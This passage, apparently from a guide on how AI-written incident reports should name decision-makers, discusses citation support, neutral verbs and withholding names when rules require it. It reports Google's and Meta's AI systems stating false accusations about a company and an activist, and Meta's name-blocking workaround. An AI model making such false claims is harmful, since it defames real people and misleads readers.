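A link alone doesn't prove a statement. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI summary that falsely said Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the complaint alleges that the sources cited in the summary didn't support the statement. Systems have improved, and *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) cites research in which most citations were correct. But that research also found that longer texts tended to have less complete support, which is a concern for a long incident report.

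### Tone, lawsuits and confidential names

A report that names Marsh in every sentence can sound like an accusation. Naming her once, with her job title, is usually enough if the wording makes clear which decisions were hers. The verb affects the tone more than her name does. "Marsh cut the night staff" is neutral, but replacing "cut" with "gutted" adds criticism.

Lawsuits may push developers to remove names instead. The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its AI, including that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol. He alleged that Meta "fixed" the problem by removing his name from the AI's answers, according to Fortune. A Meta executive apologized and admitted that the fix hadn't addressed the underlying problem. Blocking a person's name to prevent false accusations also prevents the AI from accurately reporting what that person did.

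The instruction to name who decided needs an exception for when the law or an institution's rules require the writer to leave a name out, as in a blameless review. If even a title would reveal who it was, the model shouldn't write "the source does not say who decided", because the source does identify the person. It could write "This review does not name individuals", which is true and lets the resident's family see that someone knows who decided.
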